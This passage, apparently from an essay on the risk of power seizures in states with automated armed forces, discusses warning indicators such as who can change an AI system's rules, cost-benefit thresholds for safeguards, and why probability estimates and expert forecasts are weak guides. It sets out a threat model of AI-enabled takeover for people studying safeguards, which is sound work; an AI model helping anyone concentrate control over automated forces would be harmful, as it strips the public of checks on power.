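Choosing what to monitor is the least demanding use of the models. Indicators drawn from them include who can change an AI system's rules, how many people could give an order to a decisive share of the force, and whether systems from different suppliers fail together. Davidson would also monitor whether anyone outside a company or the executive branch can see how it uses dangerous AI capabilities, along with the usual measures of press freedom, fair elections and surveillance. Most of these are easier to observe than an officer's beliefs.

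The LSE students' comparison of Haiti with its own past suggests watching for changes as well as high levels. A state where one official has just gained control of systems that used to require three officials deserves a closer look, even if its overall score is low. But no one can yet say how often such a change comes before a coup. Beger and colleagues' looser alarm raised about 100 false warnings for every correct one, even though they had 45 real events to learn from. There are no such events to test indicators for automated states against, so these indicators can justify an inspection or an audit more easily than an emergency measure.

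### For and against a rough number

Decisions about safeguards depend on some view of the risk, even if nobody writes it down. Suppose a safeguard halves the chance of a seizure, and its yearly cost is a thousandth of the damage a seizure would do. It is worth buying if the yearly risk is above 0.2 percent. That threshold falls within the range of estimates for the imaginary state, so the decision depends on how many capable groups want power, and it may be worth paying to learn more about them. If the safeguard costs only a hundred-thousandth of the damage, the threshold drops to 0.002 percent. Even the lowest estimate is higher than that, so the safeguard is worth buying anywhere in the range, even though the range is too wide for a forecast.

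A written estimate also lets others see which step they disagree with. Davidson assigns a probability of 40 percent to each of two steps. These figures are easy to dispute, which is a good reason to publish them.

People may remember the 0.3 percent and forget the range, because a product of three inputs looks like a measurement even if the most important input is a guess. It would also take a long time to learn from experience which estimate is right. Suppose ten automated states go ten years without a seizure. If the true risk were 3.3 percent a year in each, and the years were independent, the chance of this would be under 4 percent, so the high estimate would look wrong. But the chance would be 74 percent at the middle estimate and 98 percent at the low one, so a decade without seizures would hardly help to choose between those two.

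Expert judgement isn't an obvious substitute. Philip Tetlock's long study of political experts found that they struggled to beat simple extrapolation from base rates when predicting changes of leader, according to *Long range subjective probability* (2016). Their accuracy also fell the further ahead they predicted. The paper also looks at judgements over 5, 10 and 25 years, in which specialists did better than generalists on the spread of nuclear weapons but not on changes to national borders.

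Like a nuclear programme, automating an army takes years, costs a lot and leaves contracts and equipment that outsiders can see, so experts may be able to forecast how much of a force will be automated and whom it will obey. The wish to seize power leaves fewer traces, and uncertainty about it accounts for most of the spread in the estimate. An honest forecaster would report the whole range for the imaginary state, from 0.02 to 3.3 percent, identify the guess that produces most of it, and leave out the middle figure unless someone has evidence for 1 percent.
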